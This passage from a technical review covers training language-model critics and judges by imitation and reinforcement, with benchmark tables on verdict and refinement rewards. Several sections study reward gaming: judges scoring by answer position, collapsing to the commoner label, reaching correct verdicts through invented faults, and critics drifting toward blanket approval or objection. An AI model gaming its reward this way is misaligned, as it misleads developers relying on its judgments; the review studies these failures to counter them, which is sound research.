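with the average taken over critiques that the model writes. The term 1[c = c*] is 1 if the model happens to reproduce the example exactly and 0 otherwise. So imitation is a policy gradient with a very strict reward, divided by the probability of the text. The division makes up exactly for how rarely the model would write the example by itself.

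Without it, the right-hand side would be π(c*) · ∇ log π(c*). If the model gives each token of a 200-token critique a probability of 0.8, π(c*) is about 4 × 10⁻²⁰, and the critic would learn almost nothing from the example. This is why imitation can teach a critique that the model would practically never write, which reinforcement can't do. But imitation's strict reward gives no credit to a critique that explains the same double counting in different words or finds another real fault. A verdict or refinement reward credits any wording that works, and under GRPO it also penalizes critiques that fail.

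Wu and colleagues blame the division for poor generalization because it trains the model most strongly on improbable text. Their remedy, dynamic fine-tuning, multiplies the loss on each token by the token's current probability, so improbable tokens count for less. On five mathematics benchmarks, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 15.9% before fine-tuning, 18.0% after standard imitation and 31.6% after dynamic fine-tuning on the same examples.

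That is a large gain for a one-line code change, but it may not carry over to critics. If a model fails to detect a fault, it assigns a low probability to the token where an example critique first identifies that fault, and dynamic fine-tuning would then give that token almost no weight. The method also trains only on good examples, so it can't replace the evidence from failures.

### Whether a critique is easier to check than to write

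Swamy and colleagues started from a puzzle about learning from people's preferences. Developers can fit a reward model first, as with InstructGPT, or train the model on the preferences directly, with a method such as direct preference optimization (DPO). Fitting a reward model can't add any information about what people prefer, since all of it was already in the data. The researchers prove that both routes lead to the same model if reward models and the models trained with them can represent the same set of functions and training finds the best solution in each case.

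In practice, going through a reward model works better than training directly on the preference pairs. Swamy and colleagues checked this on summarization while keeping the data, the starting model and the training algorithm the same. They trained one model on the original preference pairs. For the other, they sampled 25 summaries of each text, had the reward model rank them, and trained on the best and worst. The second model performed better. Testing possible explanations one at a time, they found that extra gradient steps didn't account for the difference and that nearly tripling the number of texts to sample from barely improved the result. The second finding counts against the idea that the sampled summaries help only because there are more of them.

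Swamy and colleagues favour an explanation called the *generation–verification gap*. For many problems, recognizing a good solution is simpler than producing one, as with a completed Sudoku, so a network can learn to recognize good solutions from fewer examples. Reinforcement learning then searches only among models that do well by that simple standard. One piece of evidence is that reward models much smaller than the summarizer picked out good summaries about as well as reward models of the summarizer's size, and much larger ones did no better. Swamy and colleagues describe this as the hypothesis with the least evidence against it, which is fair given that their experiments covered one task.

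The argument is harder to apply to a critic, because a critic's job is already verification. Here it depends on whether the critique itself is easier to check than to write. A critique that claims to have found a fault often is. Finding the input "10" with k = 1 takes insight, but anyone can run the program on that input and see that it returns 6. Checking a critique that declares an answer correct can mean going through the whole answer again, which is as hard as writing the critique. If the gap between writing and checking is what makes reinforcement valuable, reinforcement should help a critic more with finding faults than with approving good answers.

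The case for reinforcement also depends on where the check comes from. In the summarization experiments, the reward model had learned from the same preferences as everything else. A test suite that runs a revised program supplies information that none of the example critiques contained, so there is no puzzle about where the new information comes from, and the case for reinforcement is simpler. A known label falls in between, because the imitation stage can use it to filter examples, but reinforcement can use it again on every new critique.

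The argument is weakest when the critic grades its own critiques, because nothing then guarantees that the grader has information the writer lacks. When Saunders and colleagues compared judging with explaining, even the direction of the gap varied between tasks. Self-grading can still help. Swamy and colleagues used a DPO-trained model's own probabilities to choose among its summaries, and the chosen ones were better than its usual output. But a separate reward model trained on the same preferences ranked the summaries considerably more accurately.

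### Does imitation only memorize?

The best-known evidence for reinforcement comes from tests of generalization by Chu and colleagues. They first trained a model by imitation, then continued with either more imitation or reinforcement, using equal amounts of computation. In one task, a card game, the model learned to make 24 with jacks, queens and kings all counting as 10, and then had to play with them counting as 11, 12 and 13. In another, it learned to follow a route using compass directions and then had to use "left" and "right".

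| Task under the new rule (text version) | Starting point | After more imitation | After reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, success rate | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Navigation, correct steps | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |

More imitation made the model worse under the new rules, and reinforcement made it better. The paper's title presents this as a general contrast, but the experiments only partly support it. The imitation-trained model scored 1.3% in navigation, which seems to be more because it kept giving answers like "north" when only "left" and "right" counted than because it had lost its sense of direction. Reinforcement training also included a program that checked the model's answers and let it try again. Reinforcement improved the card game score under the new rule by 6.0 percentage points with ten rounds of checking, but by only 0.5 with one round.

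Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, point to a further difference, in the amount of data. Reinforcement learning typically sees eight responses to each question, some right and some wrong, whereas imitation sees a single correct one. They trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on mathematics and tested it on twelve other kinds of reasoning. Reinforcement raised the average on those tasks from 33.8 to 43.8, and imitation with one response per question fell short of that. The researchers then made the imitation data more like the reinforcement data:

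- With as many correct responses as reinforcement had seen, about 39,000, imitation came close to the reinforced model.
- With about 98,000 incorrect responses added as well, it matched the reinforced model.
- With the same number of responses but a better mixture of sources, it did better than the reinforced model.

Surprisingly, incorrect responses helped. Hou and colleagues suggest that many of them contain correct intermediate steps. They also found that larger datasets include more of the rare solution methods, and that the model used those methods more often on the new tasks.

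In the last experiment, 90% of the mixture came from a model that had already been through reinforcement learning, which weakens the case against reinforcement. Chen and colleagues found something similar with their logic puzzles. When they trained the base model by imitation alone on a thousand solutions written by the reinforced model, it reached 82.0%. With solutions to the same puzzles by DeepSeek-R1, a far stronger model, it reached 17.0%. Imitation can thus pass on what reinforcement learning has discovered, in a form that suits the learner, but neither experiment shows that imitation could have achieved the same results without the earlier reinforcement learning.

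Format may also explain part of the difference in these comparisons. After imitating one response per question from a larger Qwen model, Hou and colleagues' model scored 1.1% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test on which random guessing would earn about 10%. A model scores that far below chance when it stops giving answers in the form the scoring program expects, and its knowledge may be intact. The distinction matters for critics because they have to put their verdicts in a set place for questions and criteria they haven't seen before.

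The claim that imitation memorizes therefore holds fairly well for small sets of uniform examples, which most critics learn from, but it is too strong as a general law. *CE-RM*'s 2,200 filtered critiques, one per answer and all from the same teacher, are more like the data in Chu and colleagues' experiments than like the 138,000 varied responses that let imitation catch up.

### Too much imitation

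A little imitation prepares a critic for reinforcement learning, but too much can leave it less prepared. Chu and colleagues also started reinforcement learning from a model they had deliberately trained too long on examples. The model never recovered its ability to play by the new rules and kept applying the old ones.

One cause is a loss of diversity, which researchers measure by the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities. Two equally likely tokens have an entropy of 0.69, and two tokens with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 have an entropy of 0.06. When entropy gets very low, eight critiques of the same answer become nearly identical and earn the same reward. GRPO learns by comparing those rewards, so the critic learns nothing from that answer, whether its critiques are right or wrong.

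Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained two models on mathematics for about ten passes over the data and saw entropy drop noticeably after each pass. Their remedy, adapted from PPO, compares each example token's current probability with its probability under a slightly older copy of the model, and stops raising the current probability once the ratio exceeds 1 + ε, with ε = 0.28. If the older copy gives a token a probability of 0.10, training can raise it to 0.128 before the copy is next updated. Large changes are still possible over many small steps, and entropy stayed much steadier with this method.

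The table gives the averages for both models, before and after a variant of GRPO.

| Model and test | Standard imitation | Then GRPO | Proximal imitation | Then GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 48.0 | 52.4 | 47.0 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, other subjects | 57.9 | 59.9 | 61.3 | 64.1 |
| Llama3.1-8B, mathematics | 36.8 | 40.5 | 35.9 | 41.8 |
| Llama3.1-8B, other subjects | 50.5 | 53.2 | 59.3 | 62.0 |

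In mathematics, proximal imitation starts about a point behind standard imitation and finishes about a point ahead, the same reversal that TailSFT produced in code. The larger gains on other subjects come mostly from one benchmark, IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions. Llama scored 78.1 on it before this training, 31.9 after standard imitation and GRPO, and 71.0 after proximal imitation and GRPO. A critic that had lost as much ability to follow instructions as the standard version did would be hard to use with new criteria, however accurate it was. The proximal method is slower, though. Zhu and colleagues selected the Qwen model after 1,300 steps, compared with 700 for standard imitation.

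More diversity doesn't help with a mistake that the model makes every time. In *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Sagtani and Garg (2026) had a model diagnose synthetic failures in language model training, a task close to critique. After imitating 1,200 ideal diagnoses, the model solved most of the benchmark. Sixty steps of GRPO then added 0.22 percentage points, too little to distinguish from zero, and 0.33 points on unfamiliar kinds of failure. Most of the remaining errors were identical in every sample. When all eight attempts fail in the same way, reinforcement learning would need something from outside the group, such as a hint or a new example, to make one of them succeed.

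## Rewarding the correct verdict

The simplest way to reward a critic is to compare its verdict with a known label. A program finds the verdict v in the critique and assigns the reward

r = 1 if v = y, otherwise 0

where y is the label. Nothing else in the critique affects the reward. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Critique to Verify*, used this reward to train a critic of mathematical solutions, which has to end each critique with "True" or "False" in a box. Some developers use +1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0. Under standard GRPO this changes nothing, because subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation cancels the difference.

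A critique without a readable verdict gets no reward, so the verdict reward already discourages bad formatting. Some developers, such as DeepSeek with its reasoning model R1, also reward the model for putting each part of the output where the program expects it. But a model can earn this format reward without judging anything, and the reward gives no signal if the model never gets the format right. Yang and colleagues instead taught the format by imitation, after finding that their base models sometimes repeated the instructions or the solution and produced almost no usable critiques.

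### Where the labels come from

For a pairwise judge, the label is often a person's choice between two answers. Such preferences exist for nearly every subject, but people disagree and datasets contain mistakes. Liu and colleagues relabeled part of UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, because of its poor quality. If a fifth of the labels are wrong, a judge that is always right earns the reward only 80% of the time, and training pushes it away from the correct verdict on the other pairs.

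Mathematics problems with known answers give cleaner labels. A program checks a solution's final answer against the reference answer. The result can label a single solution for a pointwise critic, or a pair of one right and one wrong solution for a pairwise critic. Training on these labels can also improve a judge's accuracy on other subjects. When Liu and colleagues removed the mathematics data from their judge's training, its accuracy on a set of difficult chat comparisons fell from 78.3% to 70.4%.

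Developers can also make labels by damaging good answers on purpose. In *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges*, Zangooei, Robati Shirzad and colleagues (2026) had one DeepSeek model rewrite answers that met a criterion, such as not leaking unsafe information, so that they violated it, and repair answers that violated it. A second DeepSeek model compared the two versions in both orders, and they kept the pair only if both verdicts matched the intended label. Altering answers in both directions makes it harder for a judge to succeed by recognizing the rewriting model's style. Adding these pairs to the training data raised an 8-billion-parameter judge's average macro-F1 on single answers from 87.9 to 90.4. Zangooei and colleagues trained only by imitation, but a reward for correct verdicts could use the same labels.

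### DeepSeek-GRM

The DeepSeek-GRM judge, which Liu and colleagues built from Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, applies the verdict reward to general requests. It first writes its own criteria, called principles, then a critique, and finally a score from 1 to 10 for each answer. In one test, a student asked for a review of behavioral neuroscience with analogies. The judge wrote four weighted principles: depth of analogies (30%), coverage (30%), clarity (20%) and engagement (20%). It scored the two answers 8 and 9, a ranking that matched the label, while a scalar reward model trained by the same team scored the other answer higher.

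An early experiment suggested that principles help only if they are good. GPT-4o judged 76.1% of the difficult chat comparisons correctly without principles, 75.9% with principles it wrote itself, and 77.8% with principles selected because they had led to the right verdict. The gain indicates how much good principles can help, but a model could not have made this selection by itself because it relied on the labels of the test questions. Training has to teach the judge to write such principles without seeing the label.

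Liu and colleagues call their imitation stage rejective fine-tuning:

1. A larger model, DeepSeek-V2.5, assesses the answers to each question three times, writing principles, a critique and scores.
2. A program discards assessments with the wrong verdict. It also discards the question if all three verdicts are right, because the question is too easy.
3. For some questions, the larger model also makes one attempt with the best answer named in the prompt. The program keeps that attempt if the verdict is right.
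4. Gemma learns to imitate the remaining 186,000 assessments, mixed with 1.07 million examples of general instructions.

The hint in step 3 produces examples for questions that the larger model can't otherwise judge. But the researchers noticed that critiques written with the hint sometimes took shortcuts, especially on reasoning problems. They give this as one argument for reinforcement learning.

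The reinforcement stage uses GRPO on 237,000 examples from the same datasets, without those that a smaller DeepSeek model judged correctly three times out of three. For each one:

1. The judge writes four assessments, each with its own principles.
2. A program extracts the scores. An assessment earns +1 if the best answer has the highest score, and −1 otherwise. If there is only one answer, its score has to equal the label, 1 for correct or 0 for incorrect.
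3. GRPO compares the four rewards and updates the judge, with a KL penalty of β = 0.08.

Scores of 8 and 9 therefore receive the same reward as scores of 1 and 10, while a tie counts as a failure. Liu and colleagues used the largest of the four penalty values they tried. When the penalty was too small, the judge tended to collapse on a few parts of the benchmarks. The two stages took 19.2 and 15.6 hours on 128 GPUs.

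Once trained, the judge can assess the same answers several times, with their order shuffled, and add up the scores. In one test, it compared two JavaScript programs for a number sequence, one of which wrongly added an extra term. Three assessments gave the faulty program 8, 5 and 7 and the correct one 8, 9 and 10. The first assessment was a tie, but the correct program won by 27 to 20 in total. A second network, the meta reward model, can improve the result by predicting whether each assessment has the right verdict, so that only the half most likely to be right are counted.

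| Version of the judge | Average accuracy on four benchmark scores (%) |
|---|---|
| General instructions only | 66.1 |
| With imitation of critiques | 68.8 |
| With reinforcement | 68.7 |
| With both | 69.9 |
| With both, but no principles | 67.5 |
| With both, 32 votes | 71.0 |
| With both, 32 votes and the meta reward model | 72.8 |

Each stage alone adds about 2.7 points and the two together add 3.8, so the judge partly learns the same thing from both. The first five rows use the judge's most probable output. When Liu and colleagues instead sampled one assessment at random, reinforcement learning made almost no difference (67.8% before, 67.9% after). With eight votes, it raised the score from 69.3% to 70.6%. Voting cancels mistakes that vary between samples but not mistakes that every sample repeats, so reinforcement learning may have made the judge's mistakes more varied without making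 them much rarer.

Voting with 32 samples also matched a 671-billion-parameter version of the judge on RewardBench, scoring 88.5% to its 88.4%. The larger judge was at a disadvantage, though, because it had been trained to imitate only 50,000 assessments and had no reinforcement learning.

The judge was weakest on questions with objectively right or wrong answers. It scored 59.8% on a benchmark that pairs correct answers with incorrect ones, below the 66.7% of a scalar reward model trained on compatible data. It scored 50.1% on the benchmark's pairs of programs, no better than guessing. When the researchers gave it reference answers, its overall score rose to 91.6%. It could compare an answer with a correct one but often couldn't work out the correct answer itself.

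Several later judges keep the sequence of criteria, critique and score but learn it with more guidance than a label can give. *CE-RM* has the judge write the criteria before it sees any answers. In *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, the judge learns from a copy of itself that can see an expert's criteria, each labeled with the answer it favours. *EnGRICH* (2026) also uses critiques written by people. If every assessment in a group reaches the wrong verdict, the judge revises one of them using a list of key points, which may produce the correct verdict that GRPO needs.

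### A judge that answers in one word

If reinforcement works by finding better reasoning, it should do little for a judge that writes none. Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation*, trained such a judge from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. It reads a record of an AI agent's attempt at a task, for instance on a website, and answers SUCCESS or FAIL. Its score for the attempt is

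s = P(SUCCESS) / ( P(SUCCESS) + P(FAIL) )

where P is the probability it gives each word. The imitation loss counts only this one word, so the verdict doesn't have to compete with hundreds of other tokens for influence. GRPO then samples eight one-word answers for each record.

Sampling can't discover anything here, because there are only two possible answers and the model's probabilities already determine the expected reward. But the two stages weight examples differently. If the judge gives the right word probability p, the gradient with respect to that word's log-odds is 1 − p for imitation and p(1 − p) for a plain policy gradient. At p = 0.01 these are 0.99 and about 0.01, and at p = 0.5 they are 0.5 and 0.25. Imitation therefore has its strongest effect on confident mistakes, while reinforcement learning barely affects them and has its strongest effect where the judge is unsure. GRPO's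 division by the standard deviation reduces this difference but doesn't remove it.

Reinforcement learning also allows different penalties for different errors. Gan and colleagues subtract λ from the reward when the judge approves a failure and μ when it rejects a success. A judge that maximizes this reward should answer SUCCESS whenever it estimates the probability of success to be above (1 + λ) / (2 + λ + μ). With λ = 1 and μ = 3, this threshold is one third, so the judge approves some attempts that it estimates are more likely to have failed than succeeded.

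Standard GRPO cancels these penalties, though. Each of the eight answers about a successful attempt earns either 1 or −μ. GRPO subtracts the mean of these rewards and divides by their standard deviation, so the advantages are the same for any μ. If the researchers used the standard formula, changing μ should have made no difference beyond chance.

The results fit that expectation. Gan and colleagues measured the share of attempts the judge could reject without human review while keeping 95% confidence that at most a tenth of the rejected attempts had succeeded. On conversations in which an agent used software tools, the share was 29.7%, 32.1% and 29.5% for μ = 1, 3 and 5, with no steady trend.

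| Attempts the judge can safely reject | Before training | After imitation | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use (1,280 test records) | 0% | 29.3% | 29.7% |
| Web tasks (200 test records) | 51.0% | 56.0% | 58.5% |

The last step adds about five records in each row, based on a single training run. When the researchers calculated the tool-use figure directly from the test scores, the imitation judge got 32.5% and a GRPO judge got 32.1%. So there is little evidence that the second stage added anything.

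GRPO can also have little to learn from when a judge is confident. *Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text* (2026) reports that, in a classification task with short labels, the answers in a group disagreed on only 21.9% of examples, so the groups for the remaining examples contributed no gradient.

Reasoning before the verdict doesn't reliably help either. When prompted to reason first, GPT-5.6 Sol could safely reject 70.4% of the web attempts, at about a hundred times the cost per decision, but none of the tool-use attempts.

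### Choosing by position

A pairwise judge can earn the verdict reward by always choosing the first answer if the preferred one usually comes first. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested several trained judges by swapping the two answers in every pair. One of them, RRM-7B, chose correctly on 75.8% of one benchmark's pairs in the original order and on 29.6% after the swap. The average is 52.7%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, so most of its apparent skill on that benchmark came from the order of the answers.

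Some judges favour the second answer. *BayesJudge* (2026) found 908 comparisons of summaries on which Claude Haiku 4.5 gave inconsistent verdicts when the order changed. It chose the second answer both times in 794 of them and the first both times in only one. The judge in *Writing-Zero* (2025) also favoured the second answer after imitation. During reinforcement, the share of pairs on which it preferred the first answer moved towards 50%. This suggests that its position bias shrank but doesn't prove it, since a judge could favour the first answer on some subjects and the second on others and still average 50%.

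Randomizing the order during training removes the easy reward. A stricter remedy shows the judge each pair in both orders and gives the reward only if both verdicts are right:

| Judge | Reward rate, random order | Reward rate, both orders right |
|---|---|---|
| Always picks the first answer | 50% | 0% |
| Guesses | 50% | 25% |
| Ignores position, right on 80% of pairs | 80% | 80% |

The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a related method, used for the judge J1, that rewards both correctness and agreement between the two orders. Agreement can't replace correctness, because a judge that always picks the longer answer will pick the same answer in both orders.

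Two judges trained with extra checks improved more on the both-orders test than their papers' baselines. *ConsistRM* (2026), which uses the consistency of a judge's verdicts in training, gained 5.3 points, compared with 1.4 for its baseline. *ReflectRM* (2026), which trains a judge to reflect on its own assessments, gained 10.2, compared with 5.4. ReflectRM's ordinary accuracy rose by only 3.7 points, so a standard benchmark would have shown much less of the improvement.

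Scoring one answer at a time removes the effect of answer order, but other order effects can remain. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) tested judges that score answers against written criteria. Even with the least biased judge, a purely cosmetic reordering changed which answer scored highest for 21–38% of prompts. Shuffling the order helps here too.

### Collapsing to the commoner label

A pointwise critic can earn a high reward by giving the same verdict every time. When Yang and colleagues trained on data in which about 75% of the solutions were wrong, their critic soon called nearly everything "False". Always saying "False" earns 0.75 on average, while a critic that judges 70% of the right solutions and 70% of the wrong ones correctly earns only 0.70. The incentive exists from the start of training, because a critic that says "False" with probability f whatever the solution has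 an expected reward of 0.75f + 0.25(1 − f) = 0.25 + 0.5f, which rises with f. With equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, the expected reward is 0.5 for any f, so the critic has to distinguish solutions to do better. Yang and colleagues balanced the data in this way, and the critic stopped collapsing to a single verdict.

*Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout* (2026) gives the same diagnosis and considers a second remedy, a larger reward for verdicts on whichever kind of solution is rarer. But all critiques of one solution share a label, so standard GRPO cancels the increase just as it cancels μ. The larger reward can work if training skips the division by the standard deviation, as Yang and colleagues' training does, or if one output contains many verdicts. For example, the reward model in *From Faithfulness to Correctness* (2025) judges an answer sentence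 by sentence. Because 86.86% of the sentences are correct, it gets an additional reward for identifying the wrong ones.

Batches with balanced classes can still give an unbalanced training signal, because groups in which every verdict earns the same reward contribute nothing. If the critic already recognizes nearly all wrong solutions, most of the remaining groups are about correct ones. *Structured Prompt Optimization* therefore draws extra examples of each class, discards the uninformative groups, and then balances the classes among the rest. A version that discarded groups without this balancing collapsed to the majority label on a set of clinical records.

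Balancing can leave a critic with many false rejections in use, when most of the answers it judges are correct. Suppose it is right on 80% of correct answers and 80% of wrong ones, and 90% of the answers are correct. Of every 100 answers, it rightly rejects 8 and wrongly rejects 18, so fewer than a third of its "Incorrect" verdicts are right. The developer may need stronger evidence before acting on a rejection.

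### Right verdicts for invented reasons

Neither random order nor balanced data can stop a critic from reaching the right verdict for a false reason. Take four critiques of the program that counts some substrings twice:

| What the critique claims | Verdict | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program counts some substrings twice | Incorrect | 1 | +0.58 |
| The program skips substrings that start with 0 | Incorrect | 1 | +0.58 |
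| The program fails on an empty string | Incorrect | 1 | +0.58 |
| The program counts some substrings twice, but the task allows this | Correct | 0 | −1.73 |

The second and third claims are false but earn full reward. The fourth critique finds the real fault but misreads the task, and it gets the only penalty.

The critic loses its reward when it objects to a correct program, so training teaches it when to object but not what to object to. A critic might use clumsy code as a cue that a program is probably wrong, then write any plausible complaint. More samples won't correct this, because the true complaint and the invented one always get the same reward. To separate them, the reward has to depend on the critique's content or on its effect on the revised answer.

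The critiques Yang and colleagues used for imitation all had the right verdict, but when human reviewers checked two samples of 30, they accepted the content of 80.0% and 76.7%. The samples are too small for a precise estimate. Still, about a fifth of the sampled critiques were wrong about the details, even though the model that wrote them could see a correct solution. In the reinforcement stage, the critic does not have a correct solution to consult.

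DeepSeek-GRM's assessments of the two JavaScript programs include a milder case. The third assessment scored the programs in the right order, but its explanation implied that the faulty program left out the two previous numbers in the sequence. The program did include them, and its real fault was the extra term. The meta reward model, which had learned only to predict whether a verdict was right, rated this assessment 1.67, above the 1.31 it gave to one that described the fault more accurately.

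## Rewarding critiques that lead to better answers

A verdict reward can't penalize a false reason for a correct verdict, but a reward for what the critique achieves often can. For this *refinement reward*, a second model reads the question, the first answer and the critique, and writes a revised answer. The critic then earns

r = 1 if the revised answer is correct, otherwise 0

Training changes only the critic. The second model stays fixed and is part of the scoring procedure. It is called the answering model here because it usually wrote the first answer too. A critique that blames the substring program's handling of empty strings would probably not earn this reward, because changing how the program handles them would still leave it returning 6 instead of 3.

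This reward is noisier than a verdict reward because it depends on two random steps, writing the critique and writing the revision. Suppose one critique leads to a correct revision 60% of the time and another 30% of the time. With one revision each, the better critique scores higher only 42% of the time, the worse one scores higher 12% of the time, and otherwise they tie. If the reward is averaged over eight revisions of each, the worse critique scores higher only about 7% of the time, but the answering model has to write eight times as many revisions.

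### A code critic trained on test results

Xie and colleagues used the refinement reward in CTRL, their method for training code critics. The critic started as Qwen2.5-Coder with 32 billion parameters, and an unchanged copy served as the answering model. After learning to imitate the critiques written with hints, the critic was trained with reinforcement learning on 18,820 programming problems, with four programs for each. It no longer received test results, which were used only to determine whether a revised program earned the reward.

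Xie and colleagues trained the critic with GRPO after dropping PPO because its value model made unstable predictions. PPO may still work for critics, though. When Xi and colleagues compared the two algorithms on mathematics, critics trained with PPO led to slightly fewer correct answers than those trained with GRPO in all six comparisons, but they still mostly improved on imitation alone.

The main test of CTRL was CodeContests, a set of difficult competition problems. All figures except the last column are percentages of all problems.

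| Critic | Correct after one revision | Wrong programs repaired | Correct programs spoiled | Discrimination (macro F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.88 | – | – | – |
| Before training | 8.36 | 2.30 | 1.82 | 61.19 |
| After imitation | 8.36 | 3.52 | 3.03 | 68.55 |
| After reinforcement | 11.76 | 4.73 | 0.85 | 69.10 |

Imitation brought most of the improvement in discrimination but did not raise the share of correct programs, because it increased the shares of repaired and spoiled programs by the same 1.2 points. Reinforcement hardly changed discrimination but raised the share of correct programs by 3.4 points, to 11.76%. Of that gain, 2.2 points came from spoiling fewer programs and 1.2 from repairing more. An untrained critic that could see the test results also reached 11.76%, so reinforcement was about as useful in practice as access to the tests would have been.

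The discrimination column averages one F1 score for programs that pass and another for programs that fail. An F1 score is high only if the critic finds most members of a class and is usually right when it assigns a program to that class. Reinforcement raised the lower score from 41.26 to 45.02 and reduced the higher one from 95.54 to 93.19. The paper gives the higher score to passing programs, but the labels are probably reversed. If these are the same programs, only 8% of them pass, and a critic can't score that high on the rare class while scoring that low on the common one. If the labels are reversed, reinforcement made the critic better at recognizing correct programs, which would help explain why it spoiled fewer of them.

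These results can also be compared with the rates that Xie and colleagues assumed in their simulation of a weak and a strong critic. The rates for the real critics follow from the results above:

| Critic | Correct programs kept | Wrong programs repaired |
|---|---|---|
| "Weak" in the simulation | 70% | 15% |
| "Strong" in the simulation | 90% | 30% |
| Real, after imitation | 62% | 3.8% |
| Real, after reinforcement | 89% | 5.1% |

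The reinforced critic keeps correct programs about as reliably as the assumed strong critic but repairs wrong ones only a sixth as often. The simulation also assumes that all wrong answers are equally easy to repair in every round. If the reinforced critic kept 89% of correct programs and repaired 5.1% of wrong ones each round, five rounds of critique and revision would bring the share of correct programs to 22%. The actual share was 16.24%, presumably because the easiest repairs happen first.

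The benefit was smaller on easier benchmarks. On LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming problems, 30.54% of first programs were correct. This rose to 32.14% after critiques by the untrained critic and 33.21% after critiques by the reinforced one. The reinforced critic's advice, such as using nested loops for the substring problem, also tended to produce slow programs. Its critiques raised the share of programs that ran out of time from 10.54% to 16.61%, while GPT-4o's critiques lowered it to 8.93%. The reward penalizes slowness only when a training test times out.

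The critic could also help a stronger model that it had not been trained with. When GPT-4o wrote the programs, one round of the critic's feedback raised the share of correct programs on CodeContests from 20.61% to 23.03%, whereas GPT-4o's own critiques raised it to 20.97%. But on LiveCodeBench, GPT-4o did better with the untrained critic (35.36%) than with the reinforced one (33.39%), so the skill learned with one answering model doesn't always transfer to another.

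### Cautious and aggressive critics

Xi and colleagues found that rewards based only on the revision produce critics that either approve too much or object too much. They trained critics of mathematical solutions with three such rewards:

| Change in the answer | Correct revision | Improvement | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, then right | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Right, then right | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Right, then wrong | 0 | −1 | 0 |
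| Wrong, then wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When trained with the reward for a correct revision or the reward for improvement, the critic spoiled fewer correct answers but didn't get much better at getting wrong ones fixed, because its critiques tended to make the answering model keep its original answer. With the correction reward, more wrong answers became right, but the critic didn't learn to leave correct answers intact. Under all three rewards, the critic became better at judging either correct or incorrect answers and worse at judging the other kind.

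The first two rewards have similar effects because the improvement reward equals the reward for a correct revision minus a constant that depends only on the first answer. The constant cancels when a training algorithm compares each critique's reward with the average reward for critiques of the same answer.

A small calculation shows how the rewards push in opposite directions. Suppose that an answer always stays the same if the critic approves it. If the critic objects, a correct answer survives 60% of the time and a wrong one becomes right 20% of the time. When the critic thinks that the answer has a 50% chance of being right, its expected rewards are:

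| Reward | Approve | Object |
|---|---|---|
| Correct revision | 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4 |
| Correction | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 | 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.16 |

Objecting brings a critic more reward than approving only if the answer's chance of being right is below 33% with the reward for a correct revision, or below 71% with the correction reward. In Xi and colleagues' early experiments, the 3-billion-parameter answering model solved 66% of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. At the rates assumed here, a critic that couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones would do best to approve everything under the first reward and object to everything under the second.

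This may also be why CTRL's critic didn't become overly cautious on code. On CodeContests, 92% of first programs are wrong, so a critic that approves programs without checking them is rarely rewarded.

Xi and colleagues' remedy, Critique-RL, adds a reward for correct verdicts and splits the reinforcement stage into two phases. (An imitation stage on 6,000 critiques comes before both.) The first phase trains only the verdict, maximizing

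E[ r_verdict ] − β · KL(critic, imitation model)

where r_verdict is the verdict reward. The second phase introduces the revision but keeps the verdict reward, maximizing

E[ r_refine + β₁ · r_verdict ] − β₂ · KL(critic, first-phase model)

where r_refine is the refinement reward. The KL penalty now keeps the critic close to a model that already judges well. The paper gives β₁ as 0.2 in its main text and 0.9 in its appendix, so the exact balance is unclear, though in either case a correct revision is worth more than a correct verdict.

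In the comparison below, the critic and the answering model are both Qwen2.5 models with 7 billion parameters. The CTRL results come from Xi and colleagues' own application of that method to mathematics. "Answers" is the percentage of answers that are correct after revision, and "verdicts" is the percentage of first answers judged correctly.

| Critic | MATH answers | MATH verdicts | GSM8K answers | GSM8K verdicts | AQuA answers | AQuA verdicts |
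|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7 | – | 75.7 | – | 63.4 | – |
| Imitation | 51.8 | 67.6 | 78.8 | 79.4 | 59.5 | 68.7 |
| CTRL | 53.9 | 71.4 | 81.4 | 83.4 | 65.0 | 71.7 |
| Critique-RL | 58.4 | 85.2 | 87.7 | 90.4 | 65.8 | 78.1 |

Critique-RL has the best results in every column, and it also ranks above CTRL with the 3-billion-parameter models. On AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems, training the critic by imitation alone led to worse answers than using no critic.

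The clearest sign of excessive caution comes from a test with a much larger answering model, Qwen2.5-72B. The critics still had 7 billion parameters.

| | MATH-500 | TheoremQA |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that are correct | 79.1% | 21.4% |
| Correct verdicts after imitation | 80.2% | 23.0% |
| Correct verdicts with CTRL | 79.4% | 21.1% |
| Correct verdicts with Critique-RL | 89.2% | 46.6% |

The imitation and CTRL critics probably approved nearly every answer, because their accuracy on both benchmarks was close to what a critic would get by approving everything, which is the share of answers that were correct. Critique-RL doubled the critic's accuracy on TheoremQA, a set of university-level problems, but it stayed below the 79% that a critic would get by rejecting every answer, so it was still too lenient with unfamiliar problems. It raised the share of correct answers there by only 2.1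 points.

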